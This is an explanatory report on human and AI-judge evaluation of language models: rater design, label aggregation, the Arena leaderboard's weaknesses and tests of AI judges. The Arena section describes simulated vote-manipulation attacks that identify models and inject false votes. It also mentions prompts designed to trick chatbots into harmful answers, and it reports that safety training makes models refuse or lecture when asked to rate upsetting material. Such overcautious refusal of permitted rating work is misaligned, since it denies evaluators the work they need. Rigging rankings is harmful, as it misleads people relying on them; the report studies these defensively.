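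Shuffling also deals with habits such as favouring the first answer. Zouhar and colleagues found very little difference between scores for translations in different positions. But their raters were professionals who had to mark errors in every translation. People casually choosing the nicer of two answers may be more likely to skim the second.

Seeing one model's answer can affect how a rater judges another model's answer to the same prompt. Kroll and Kraus avoided this with a Latin square design. They had two models summarise 35 meetings, and each of their 65 raters judged summaries from both models but saw only one of the two summaries of any meeting. The drawback is that different people score the two summaries of a meeting, so differences in strictness between raters add noise.

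Practice items can teach raters how to use the scale. Kroll and Kraus showed their raters one excellent summary and one poor one before they began. Zouhar and colleagues' raters practised on translations into English before rating translations into Japanese, which let the researchers plant the same known errors for every language pair. If the target is human judgement, practice should be more limited. Raters who see an example labelled "excellent" learn what the designer likes, and their scores may then agree for that reason.

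For the 2025 contest, WMT's organisers dropped their usual quality checks, which they considered costly and unreliable. Instead, Kocmi and colleagues had all the raters for each language complete the same control task to estimate how strict and how reliable each person was. This takes some rating time, but it avoids mistaking a strict rater for a careless one.

To limit fatigue, the organisers split the ESA work into tasks of about an hour. For MQM, which takes more effort, they cut documents off after at most 12 source sentences, so raters would miss an inconsistency that appears later. These limits are sensible precautions, but the organisers didn't test whether ratings got worse after an hour.

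### What WMT found in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 contest had 60 systems, too many for people to rate fully, so the organisers used automatic scores to choose about 18 for each language pair. Raters used ESA for most pairs and MQM for two, and two people rated each segment. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the highest automatic score in all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably lower than the best systems. The top group for each pair was the best system and any others that the ratings couldn't clearly separate from it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 15 pairs, while human translations were in it for only 6.

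Kocmi and colleagues also found that raters' speed and the number of errors they marked varied widely between language pairs, but neither predicted how well raters agreed. An evaluator therefore can't assume that raters who work more slowly or mark more errors are doing better work.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every system except obviously broken ones, using contrastive evaluation. Under a related call (WMT, 2026), raters would gradually see fewer outputs from the weaker systems. This saves money because a system clearly near the bottom doesn't need a precise score. The title of the results paper, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, includes "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

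This method makes average scores harder to compare, because different systems are rated on different texts. *In the Blind* therefore compares its entry with another system only on texts where raters scored both. As weaker systems drop out, the remaining ones also appear beside stronger systems more often, which lowered scores slightly in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment.

*In the Blind* reports that translations people wrote from scratch had the highest average in 2026, whether each segment or each document was given equal weight. This doesn't show that people had overtaken machines since 2025, because human translations were available for only 6 of the 16 language pairs analysed, and the 2026 contest used different texts and some new language pairs.

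### Raters can only choose what they see

Raters can't reveal much about their preferences when the answers they compare are alike. In 2025, WMT's organisers addressed this by keeping only the half of the test material on which the systems' translations differed most. This makes the ranking cheaper, but the average score no longer describes performance on ordinary texts.

The problem is more serious when an evaluator wants to learn about people's values. Zhang and colleagues compare it to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. Evaluators usually generate the options by having a model answer the same prompt several times independently. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four such answers included at least one that expressed traditional values.

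If every answer had the same chance $p$ of expressing traditional values, the chance of finding at least one in a set of four would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^4$$

A result of 15% corresponds to a $p$ of about 4%. Raising the share of sets to 60% would take at least 23 independent answers per prompt, far more than a rater could compare. Making the model's choice of words more random didn't reliably help, because answers can differ in wording but express the same values.

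Zhang and colleagues recommend negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They use a single prompt to ask the model for four answers "that represent diverse values", without naming any particular values. Because the model writes all four answers in one response, it can make each one different from the others.

| Value expressed by at least one of four answers | Independent answers | Negatively correlated answers |
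|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival (an emphasis on security) | 30% | 53% |

Models also learned people's differing preferences better when the answers being compared were deliberately varied. Zhang and colleagues couldn't reliably steer models towards traditional or survival values by training them on comparisons between answers from 21 models. Training on comparisons between four varied answers from a single model worked much better. The researchers then used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons.

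The method still leaves out traditional answers in 40% of sets and survival answers in 47%. An answer might also caricature an unfamiliar viewpoint, and raters could then reject the answer because it was badly written. The evaluator can check this by asking people who hold that view whether the answer expresses it fairly.

Deliberately varied answers are useful for finding out what people want, but less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because users will mostly see its ordinary answers. An evaluator with both aims should collect separate ratings of varied and ordinary answers.

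### Repeating an evaluation

Belz and colleagues estimated in 2023 that less than 5% of human evaluations of language systems had enough public information, and no prohibitive obstacles, for someone else to repeat them (cited in Elangovan and colleagues). The share rose to about 20% when the original authors helped. These figures cover whether a study could be run again, not whether it would give the same result.

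Belz and several of the same researchers lead ReproHum, a project in which many laboratories rerun earlier human evaluations. When the project looked for studies to rerun, only 13% of the papers it considered had enough obtainable information and few enough obstacles. All but one of the experiments it selected had flaws that made an exact repeat hard to justify, so it decided instead to standardise each experiment and then run it twice. Belz and colleagues also surveyed studies that researchers had managed to repeat. The new scores were often quite different and didn't always support the original conclusions.

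Some of the missing information is basic. Kroll and Kraus cite reviews of research on summaries in which most papers didn't appear to use any test of statistical significance, and few reported their sample sizes. For others to repeat an evaluation, its report should include:

- the exact question, instructions, practice items and screenshots of the task
- the prompts and answers, how the evaluator chose them, and the version and settings of each model
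- who the raters were, how the evaluator found, trained and paid them, and which of them the evaluator excluded and why
- how many people rated each item, and in what order they saw the answers
- every individual rating, with an anonymous code for the rater
- the formula that turns the ratings into a result

The individual ratings are especially useful because they let other people correct omissions in the report. WMT's organisers released their 2026 data without saying whether the official score gave equal weight to each segment or to each document. *In the Blind* could calculate both versions because the data included the individual ratings.

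### A worked specification

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models for a chatbot that answers patients' questions after a knee replacement. It wants to know which model's replies patients prefer and whether the advice is safe. The table shows one way to design the rating task.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Items | Real questions from past patients, used with consent, with names removed and any earlier messages shown |
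| Candidate answers | One reply from each model to each question, with the settings the hospital would use |
| Safety check | Two pharmacists mark wrong doses and missing warnings in every reply; patients see only pairs in which both replies pass |
| Raters | 80 people who have had a knee replacement in the past year |
| Main question | "Which reply would you rather have received?" |
| Options | Reply 1, Reply 2, both good, both poor, "I can't judge because I don't understand a reply" |
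| Follow-up | "Is anything in this reply disrespectful?" (yes or no for each reply) |
| Names and order | No model names; the computer shuffles the questions and the position of the replies for each rater |
| Practice | Two pairs that explain the buttons without suggesting which reply is better |
| Session | 12 pairs and one repeated pair with the replies swapped, about 25 minutes in total |

If 60 questions pass the safety check, 80 patients rating 12 pairs each will provide 16 ratings per question, not counting the repeats. The hospital removes the whole pair when either reply fails the check. Otherwise, a model that failed on the difficult questions would get ratings only for the easy ones. The hospital should also report how many replies from each model failed, since a model that often gives unsafe advice shouldn't win because patients like its remaining replies. Kroll and Kraus used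 a similar filter in a study of a customer-service chatbot, where raters judged a reply's detail only after marking it as correct.

The pharmacists and the patients need different instructions. The pharmacists have a prescriptive task, so they should get the hospital's drug guidelines and practise on replies with known errors until they apply the guidelines consistently. The patients should judge replies by their own idea of a good one. They choose between two replies instead of scoring each, because the hospital will use only one model and the pharmacists have already removed the dangerous replies.

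Before recruiting all 80 patients, the hospital should try the task on five or six and ask them to explain the main question in their own words. If some think they have to pick the medically correct reply, the hospital would need to reword the question, for instance by adding that a pharmacist has already checked both replies.

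## How should conflicting ratings be combined?

The 80 patients in the hospital's study would make 960 choices between two models' replies, and the hospital would have to combine those choices into one decision. It could do this by counting votes, for example. Every rule for combining ratings rests on an assumption about why raters disagree, so a rule that suits the pharmacists' safety check may not suit the patients' preferences.

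### Methods that assume one true label

Majority vote gives each item the label that most raters chose. Some teams instead discard the items that raters disagree on, or have the raters discuss them until they agree on a label. Kraus and Kroll point out that all these methods assume that each item has a single true label.

When that assumption holds, a majority vote can be much more accurate than one person. If five pharmacists judge a dose independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if a question is so misleading that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Pharmacists who all learned from the same outdated textbook wouldn't be independent, and adding more of them wouldn't correct the book's errors.

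Majority vote counts every rater equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate, without needing an answer key. A common way to run it is:

1. Label each item by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they match those labels.
3. Label the items again, giving the more accurate raters more weight.
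4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

The full method also estimates which mistakes each rater tends to make, so it can correct for a pharmacist who calls too many doses unsafe. In a simplified version with two equally common labels and a single accuracy $p$ for each rater, the weight of a vote is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater with an estimated accuracy of 98% gets a weight of 3.9, one with 80% gets 1.4, and one who guesses gets 0.

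This method works well for doses but can override a minority's view when human judgement is the target. Suppose ten people judge whether 100 replies about a small religion are demeaning, and three of the ten belong to it. Everyone sees 80 of the replies the same way. The three members find the other 20 demeaning, and the seven outsiders don't. Each outsider also makes two slips. Majority vote labels all 20 disputed replies "not demeaning", so the method estimates an accuracy of 98% for each outsider and 80% for each member.

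Now suppose that only five of these people rate the next reply. The three members call it demeaning and the two outsiders don't. A simple majority vote would label the reply demeaning, but the weighted vote labels it not demeaning, by 7.8 to 4.2. The members were perfectly consistent and probably understood the replies better, but the method can't distinguish a different view from a mistake. Collecting more ratings from the same ten people would only make its low estimates of the members' accuracy more certain.

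### Keeping the whole distribution

A soft label records how the ratings split, which a majority label discards. Suppose 60 of 100 raters call a joke offensive, and an evaluator wants to know how well two classifiers predict people's reactions. Classifier 1 predicts that 65% will call it offensive, and Classifier 2 predicts 95%. Both match the majority label, so a test based on majority vote would score them equally, although Classifier 1 is closer to the actual share.

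Cross-entropy compares the raters' distribution $p$ with the predicted distribution $q$:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$JS(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Lower is better on both measures.

| | Predicted share | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
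|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 65% | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Classifier 2 | 95% | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Perfect prediction | 60% | 0.67 | 0 |

Jensen-Shannon divergence is easier to interpret than cross-entropy because it always ranges from 0 to 1. The best possible cross-entropy depends on how divided the raters are, and cross-entropy becomes infinite if a classifier assigns zero probability to a label that any rater chose. That heavy penalty can be useful when a developer wants to discourage overconfidence.

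Soft labels need more raters than majority vote does. If 60% of a population finds a joke offensive, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 28% of the time, and the joke will look uncontroversial. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has at least ten raters for more than 2,500 of its sets of answers. Soft labels can also count careless ratings as disagreement. If everyone finds a joke offensive but 10% of raters click at random, about 5% will seem to disagree.

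### Deciding whose votes count

A soft label still reflects whoever happened to be on the panel. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the evaluator state whose votes should count. A model first learns to predict how each individual rater in a dataset would label a new item. The evaluator then specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system repeatedly draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their votes and combines them. In their study, the juries that practitioners composed for a toxicity classifier changed 14% of its decisions.

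A jury's composition can matter a lot. For the reply about "the lynching tree", 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters chose "unsafe". At those rates, a jury with two Black and ten White members would cast about 5.0 of its 12 votes for "unsafe" on average, while one with six of each would cast about 6.3, so the verdict would probably change.

Someone makes this choice in every evaluation, because whoever recruits a panel also decides whose votes count. Jury learning lets outsiders see the choice and object to it, but its jurors' votes are predictions. The PluriHarms study found that a person's earlier ratings help to predict new ones, but the errors were still large. For an important decision, recruiting real people in the chosen proportions would be safer.

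The evaluator can also keep the groups' results separate. Suppose 95% of the hospital's patients read its advice in English and 5% in Polish, and the hospital asks whether the replies are clear.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English readers who find the replies clear | 90% | 84% |
| Polish readers who find the replies clear | 50% | 80% |
| All patients | 88% | 84% |
| Worst-group score | 50% | 80% |

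The worst-group score is a model's score from the group least satisfied with it. Model 1 has the best overall average, but half of the Polish readers can't follow its advice, so the hospital might reasonably prefer Model 2.

Worst-group scores exaggerate problems when the groups are small. If ten groups of 25 people each have a true satisfaction rate of 80%, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 67% by chance alone. The score also gives a lot of power to whoever defines the groups.

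### From comparisons to a ranking

Public leaderboards have to rank hundreds of models from votes on pairs. A model's average win rate isn't a fair score because it depends on which opponents the model met. The Bradley-Terry model, which Arena uses, takes the opponents' strength into account:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of models A and B. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards usually multiply them by about 174 and add a constant to put them on the chess rating scale.

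| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the stronger model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The Bradley-Terry model can predict the result of a pairing that never took place. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time.

The Arena leaderboard, originally called Chatbot Arena, first used the Elo system from chess, which updates scores after every game. According to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Elo rankings depend heavily on settings that the operator chooses. Bradley-Terry has no such settings, so it may be the best option for large datasets with equal numbers of comparisons for each model.

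It still relies on assumptions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three: the votes are an unbiased sample, preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), and a chain of comparisons links every model to every other.

### What an average preference hides

Suppose 60% of people choose A over B nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose B nine times in ten. A then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the votes, a lead of about 56 Elo points. A leaderboard would show the same gap if everyone mildly preferred A. But in the divided population, people would get the answer they prefer 58% of the time if everyone were given A, and 90% of the time if each person used their favourite.

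Problems of this kind are familiar in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into a group decision. Its best-known example is a cycle. Suppose the raters form three groups of equal size, which rank three answers as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

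If two-thirds of raters prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, then most raters would prefer another answer to whichever one the evaluator picks. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, as it would if the raters had no preference among them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when a model learns one score per answer from people who want different things. They call anything that affects a rating but isn't in the data "hidden context", including the rater's identity, mood and reading of the instructions. They proved that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard method, which fits a Bradley-Terry model, ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it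 to each of the others.

The Borda count can put an answer first even though most raters prefer another. If 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, then the Borda count puts B first, even though 60% prefer A.

| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
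| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B comes first, although 60% of people prefer A to both of the other answers. This isn't obviously wrong, because A is the last choice of 40% of people and B is nobody's last choice. But if the evaluator removes C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. The order of two models on a leaderboard can therefore depend on which other models it includes.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who want to influence a model have this incentive.

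Comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. In an example from the paper, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most of the customers are wealthy and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly benefits most users and badly harms those who need the money. The paper proves that no method using only such comparisons can always identify the answer with the greatest average benefit. An evaluator who needs to know how strongly people feel has to ask them, but giving more weight to strong feelings rewards whoever has the most extreme views.

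As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a range of scores for each answer. A developer can take a wide range as a warning that people, or instructions, conflict. They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary scoring model trained on the mixed ratings gave the harmful answer the higher score 25% of the time. A version that scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

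### Choosing the best of many entries

Arena's ranking relies on the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of unbiased sampling. Singh and colleagues argue that private testing violates this assumption, because a developer can try several versions of a model and release only the one that scores highest. Each score is partly luck, so the highest of many probably overstates the model's quality. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes with both companies.

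To measure the effect, they secretly entered the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. A 17-point gap is unremarkable for such intervals, but the reply doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who could publish either score would choose 1069. With intervals that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

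More votes reduce this luck. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each and falls to zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulation is less useful. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in their text. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, objects that the size of the gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed.

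Real versions of a model also differ for reasons other than luck. Singh and colleagues entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. Arena regards selecting among versions as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but this selection finds the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the most accurate.

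Meta's Llama 4 is an example of the risk, because Meta entered a different version in Arena from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison also criticised Arena's first reply to Singh and colleagues for ignoring their point about choosing the best of many hidden scores.

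Developers can learn from Arena's data as well as its scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 30%. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. As Arena pointed out, an AI judge scores that test, so the result doesn't show how many human votes a developer could gain.

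### Close rankings and false votes

The top models are often so close that a few votes decide their order. Huang, Shen and colleagues showed in 2025 that removing two carefully chosen votes from about 57,000 changed which model came first in an Arena dataset. Exactly those two votes are unlikely to be lost by accident, so the result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied and that a leaderboard shouldn't present either as the winner.

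Since November 2025, Arena has published a rank spread for each model, which gives the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow. In an example from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its ranking code, OpenAI's o3 has 1,079 points, and its interval overlaps those of the next five models, the lowest of which is an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick with 1,067. The rank spread is conservative, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is unlikely to be due to chance. If the errors in the two scores are independent, a gap as large as the one between o3 and Maverick would appear between equal models only about 2% of the time.

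Close scores also make cheating easier. Suppose a model has won half of its 10,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Adding 300 false wins would raise its score by about 10 points. In the earlier example, that would be enough to lift Maverick past three models.

Hiding the models' names is a weak defence. In another 2025 paper, Huang, Nasr and colleagues, including members of Arena's team, found that an attacker could identify which model had written a reply with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline simulation, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. Min, Pang and colleagues reported in the same year that hundreds could be enough, partly because Bradley-Terry scores all depend on each other, so an attacker can help the target model by voting against its rivals without waiting for it to appear. Both attacks were simulated, and they don't show that anyone has manipulated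 the live ranking.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several defences. In July 2025 the company strengthened a filter for conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name. The filter removes less than 4% of votes. In September the company began to discard votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. The changelog doesn't report how many false votes this catches, and a patient attacker could imitate an ordinary voter. It might also discard votes from sincere people with unusual tastes, much as the Dawid-Skene method discounts a consistent minority.

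### Separating style from substance

Voters may choose an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate this effect from the quality of the content. The research group LMSYS (2024), which then published the leaderboard, released their method in August 2024. It adds a style term to the Bradley-Terry model:

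$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b+\gamma z)}}$$

For length, $z$ is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. An answer of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts as much longer than one of 20, but one of 520 counts as only slightly longer than one of 500. The votes determine $\gamma$, the strength of the effect. Headings, bold text and lists have similar terms.

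Suppose that when two answers are equally good, one that is twice as long as the other wins 55% of the time instead of 50%. A model whose answers are always twice as long as its rivals' would then gain about 35 rating points from length, and style control would remove them.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

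Style control can remove too much. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and the regression could attribute that advantage to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised experiments. Style may also be part of what the evaluator wants to measure. A developer choosing a model for people who like well-organised answers might want the uncorrected ranking. In August 2025 Arena made plain Bradley-Terry the default again for its leaderboard of web-search models, because style affected those votes differently.

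The same technique can correct for other biases. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes cast when its software turned an ordinary chat into a comparison. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias.

None of these corrections measures whether an answer is true. In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with automatic fact-checks of more than 2 million claims. By default, the fact-checks get 25% of the weight. Scores for preference and factual accuracy were only weakly related, which is good evidence that votes are a poor substitute for fact-checking. But the data don't establish that the weight should be 25%. Arena also plots how each model's score changes with the weight, which is more informative than a ranking at a single weight.

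*Style Over Substance* (2025) recommends a separate ranking for each quality. In its experiments, this improved AI judges' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy. Separate questions can't give raters knowledge they lack, though, and crowdworkers' evaluations didn't improve significantly.

### Arena's current rules

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules in force in October 2026. These rules include only part of what Singh and colleagues recommended.

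| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Developers see the scores of unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers may test several versions, and the rules give no number |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such quota |
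| Show models in the pairings that most reduce uncertainty | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list |

If voters tested a model before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena first promised to do this only for developers who had tested more than ten versions at once. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena also gives less weight to pairings that appear often, so that popular models don't dominate the calculation.

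New votes should gradually correct a score that was high by luck, but they can't correct for a developer choosing the version Arena's voters like best, because those voters will go on liking it. Publishing every private score would at least show how much selection had taken place. Developers might then test fewer experimental models, but that seems an acceptable drawback given how many decisions the ranking influences.

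### Which method fits which purpose

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable method | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a dose is correct | Majority vote, or Dawid-Skene if raters differ in skill | Accuracy on items with known answers |
| How well a classifier predicts people's reactions | Soft labels | The number of raters per item and who they were |
| Whether a particular community would want a post removed | Jury learning, or a real panel in the same proportions | The make-up of the jury and the reason for it |
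| Which of many models voters prefer overall | Bradley-Terry | Rank spreads, and results with and without style control |
| Whether a model fails some of its users | Results by group and the worst-group score | The size of each group |

Some results shouldn't be combined into a single score. If most patients prefer Model 1 but it gives more dangerous advice, no weighting of warmth against safety can settle which model the hospital should use, and a combined score would hide that choice from the people responsible for it. A single score is also misleading when two large groups want opposite things, or when preferences form a cycle. The developer of a general chatbot may be able to avoid a conflict between groups by letting users choose which style of answer they get.

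The hospital can buy only one model, so it has to choose. It should put the safety failures, the patients' votes and the results for each language side by side, and the managers who choose should explain which difference they based their decision on.

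## When can an AI judge stand in for human raters?

The hospital would have to collect its patients' 960 choices again whenever a supplier updated its model. An AI judge could compare the same replies in minutes, but to find out whether it could replace the patients, the managers would have to check its choices against some that patients had made.

### The case for AI judges

AI judges are cheap, and fast enough for developers to test every small change to a model the day they make it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, add that an AI judge doesn't get tired. It may also have more medical or legal expertise than any worker available on a crowdsourcing platform.

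AI judges can also explain their scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) warns that studies have praised these explanations without checking whether they reflect how the model reached the score.

Consistent scores are not enough to show that an AI judge can stand in for human raters. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges scored each answer ten times, with some randomness in their word choice. Scores for the same answer varied, and they bunched near the top of the scale, so good and bad answers often tied. A developer can make the scores more consistent by reducing the randomness, but a judge can then repeat the same mistake every time. In Tiwari's *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges scored 300 answers three times. They gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of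 the answers, but their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters. Both judges are old, and the human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.97, which is suspiciously high for separate opinions about quality. Even so, the study is a simple example of ratings that are consistent without being valid.

### The 80% figure from 2023

Much of the early confidence in AI judges came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It reported that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices between two answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The comparison used about 3,000 votes from experts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and another 3,000 from visitors to Chatbot Arena.

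That figure counts only votes that named a winner. The researchers showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its two verdicts conflicted, so excluding ties also excluded these inconsistent verdicts. On the first part of the MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. Agreement between experts fell similarly, from 81% to 63%. On both measures, GPT-4 agreed with experts at least as often as they agreed with each other, but with ties included, that was only about two-thirds of the time.

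The contradictions were common when two answers were alike. In a test with very similar pairs, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and an early Claude model only 24%. GPT-4 was also misled into accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 mathematics trials, although this fell to 3 when the researchers supplied a correct solution. Researchers still cite the 80% figure, although those models are long obsolete.

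### Agreement depends on the task

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human raters on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets. The models mostly received the same instructions as the raters. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, which did best overall. The last column shows how well a single rater agreed with the whole panel, where the researchers could estimate this.

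| What people had rated | Measure | GPT-4o and the panel | One rater and the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in solving school mathematics problems | Correlation | 0.82 | – |
| Machine-written recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English-to-German translations | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in conversations about set topics | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Whether an answer follows instructions | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
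| Whether a summary is faithful to its source | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of medical answers | Kappa | 0.01 | – |
| Safety of a chatbot's replies (DICES) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o predicted the panel's ratings of recipes better than a single person did, but on the safety dataset DICES its kappa was negative, meaning that it agreed with people less often than chance would produce. Bavaresco and colleagues partly blame safety training, which leads models to refuse or lecture when asked to rate upsetting material. They replaced invalid answers with random ratings, which could explain a kappa near zero but not a negative one.

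On graded scales, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up. But the experts and non-experts mostly rated different material. In the two-panel study of news summaries, where both panels rated the same texts, the AI judge agreed far more closely with the experts.

The models also agreed with people more about human-written text than about machine-written text, which is a problem because evaluators mostly want judges to assess machine output. The models may be biased towards machine-written text, but the two kinds of text came from different tasks, which could also explain the gap.

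### The alternative annotator test

None of these coefficients tells an evaluator whether a judge is good enough. If people agree with each other only 66% of the time, a judge that agrees with them 66% of the time may be as good as another person. Calderon and colleagues therefore compare the judge with the raters it would replace:

1. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the judge.
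2. The evaluator leaves out one rater. For each item, the evaluator checks how many of the remaining raters gave the same label as the judge, and how many gave the same label as the rater left out.
3. The judge's share is the percentage of items on which it matched the others at least as well as the left-out rater did. The rater's share is the reverse. Ties count towards both.
4. The evaluator subtracts an allowance from the rater's share because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained workers and 10 for crowdworkers.
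5. The judge beats the rater if its share is still higher by more than chance would explain.
6. The evaluator repeats this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that three pharmacists and an AI judge label 100 replies as safe or unsafe, and we compare the judge with the first pharmacist on how well each matches the other two. The judge matches them better on 15 replies, the pharmacist does on 20, and they tie on 65. The judge therefore does at least as well as the pharmacist on 80% of replies, and the pharmacist does at least as well as the judge on 85%. The allowance for experts lowers the pharmacist's figure to 65%, which gives the judge a 15-point lead that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The judge then counts as beating the pharmacist, although the pharmacist did slightly better before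 the allowance. With the allowance for crowdworkers, the judge's lead would be only 5 points, which could easily be chance.

The allowance makes sense when cheaper ratings are worth a few more mistakes. It makes less sense for a drug check, where the allowance is largest because pharmacists are expensive. Calderon and colleagues let evaluators choose another value if they justify it, and a hospital could reasonably choose zero.

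They ran the test with six models on ten datasets. With plain instructions, almost every model passed on four datasets, including one of restaurant reviews, but none passed on MT-Bench with ties as a third option. GPT-4o matched the majority on MT-Bench 68% of the time, so the kind of agreement that looked like parity in 2023 wasn't enough to pass. But failing on MT-Bench doesn't prove that a model is a worse judge than people, because each expert had rated only about 82 items.

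### What a pass shows

Passing the test is evidence that, on similar items, the judge predicts the ratings of the others on this panel about as well as another rater of the same kind would, once the allowance for cost is made. It isn't evidence that the panel's ratings were correct. A judge can pass more easily when the raters are careless, so Calderon and colleagues want evaluators to report who the raters were and how well they agreed.

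A judge can pass without distinguishing good answers from bad. In SummEval, the dataset of news summaries, 89% of people's scores for consistency with the article were 5s. Mistral, a small model, also gave mostly 5s and passed the test for this quality, while stronger models failed. Across all four qualities, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction for lopsided scores like these.

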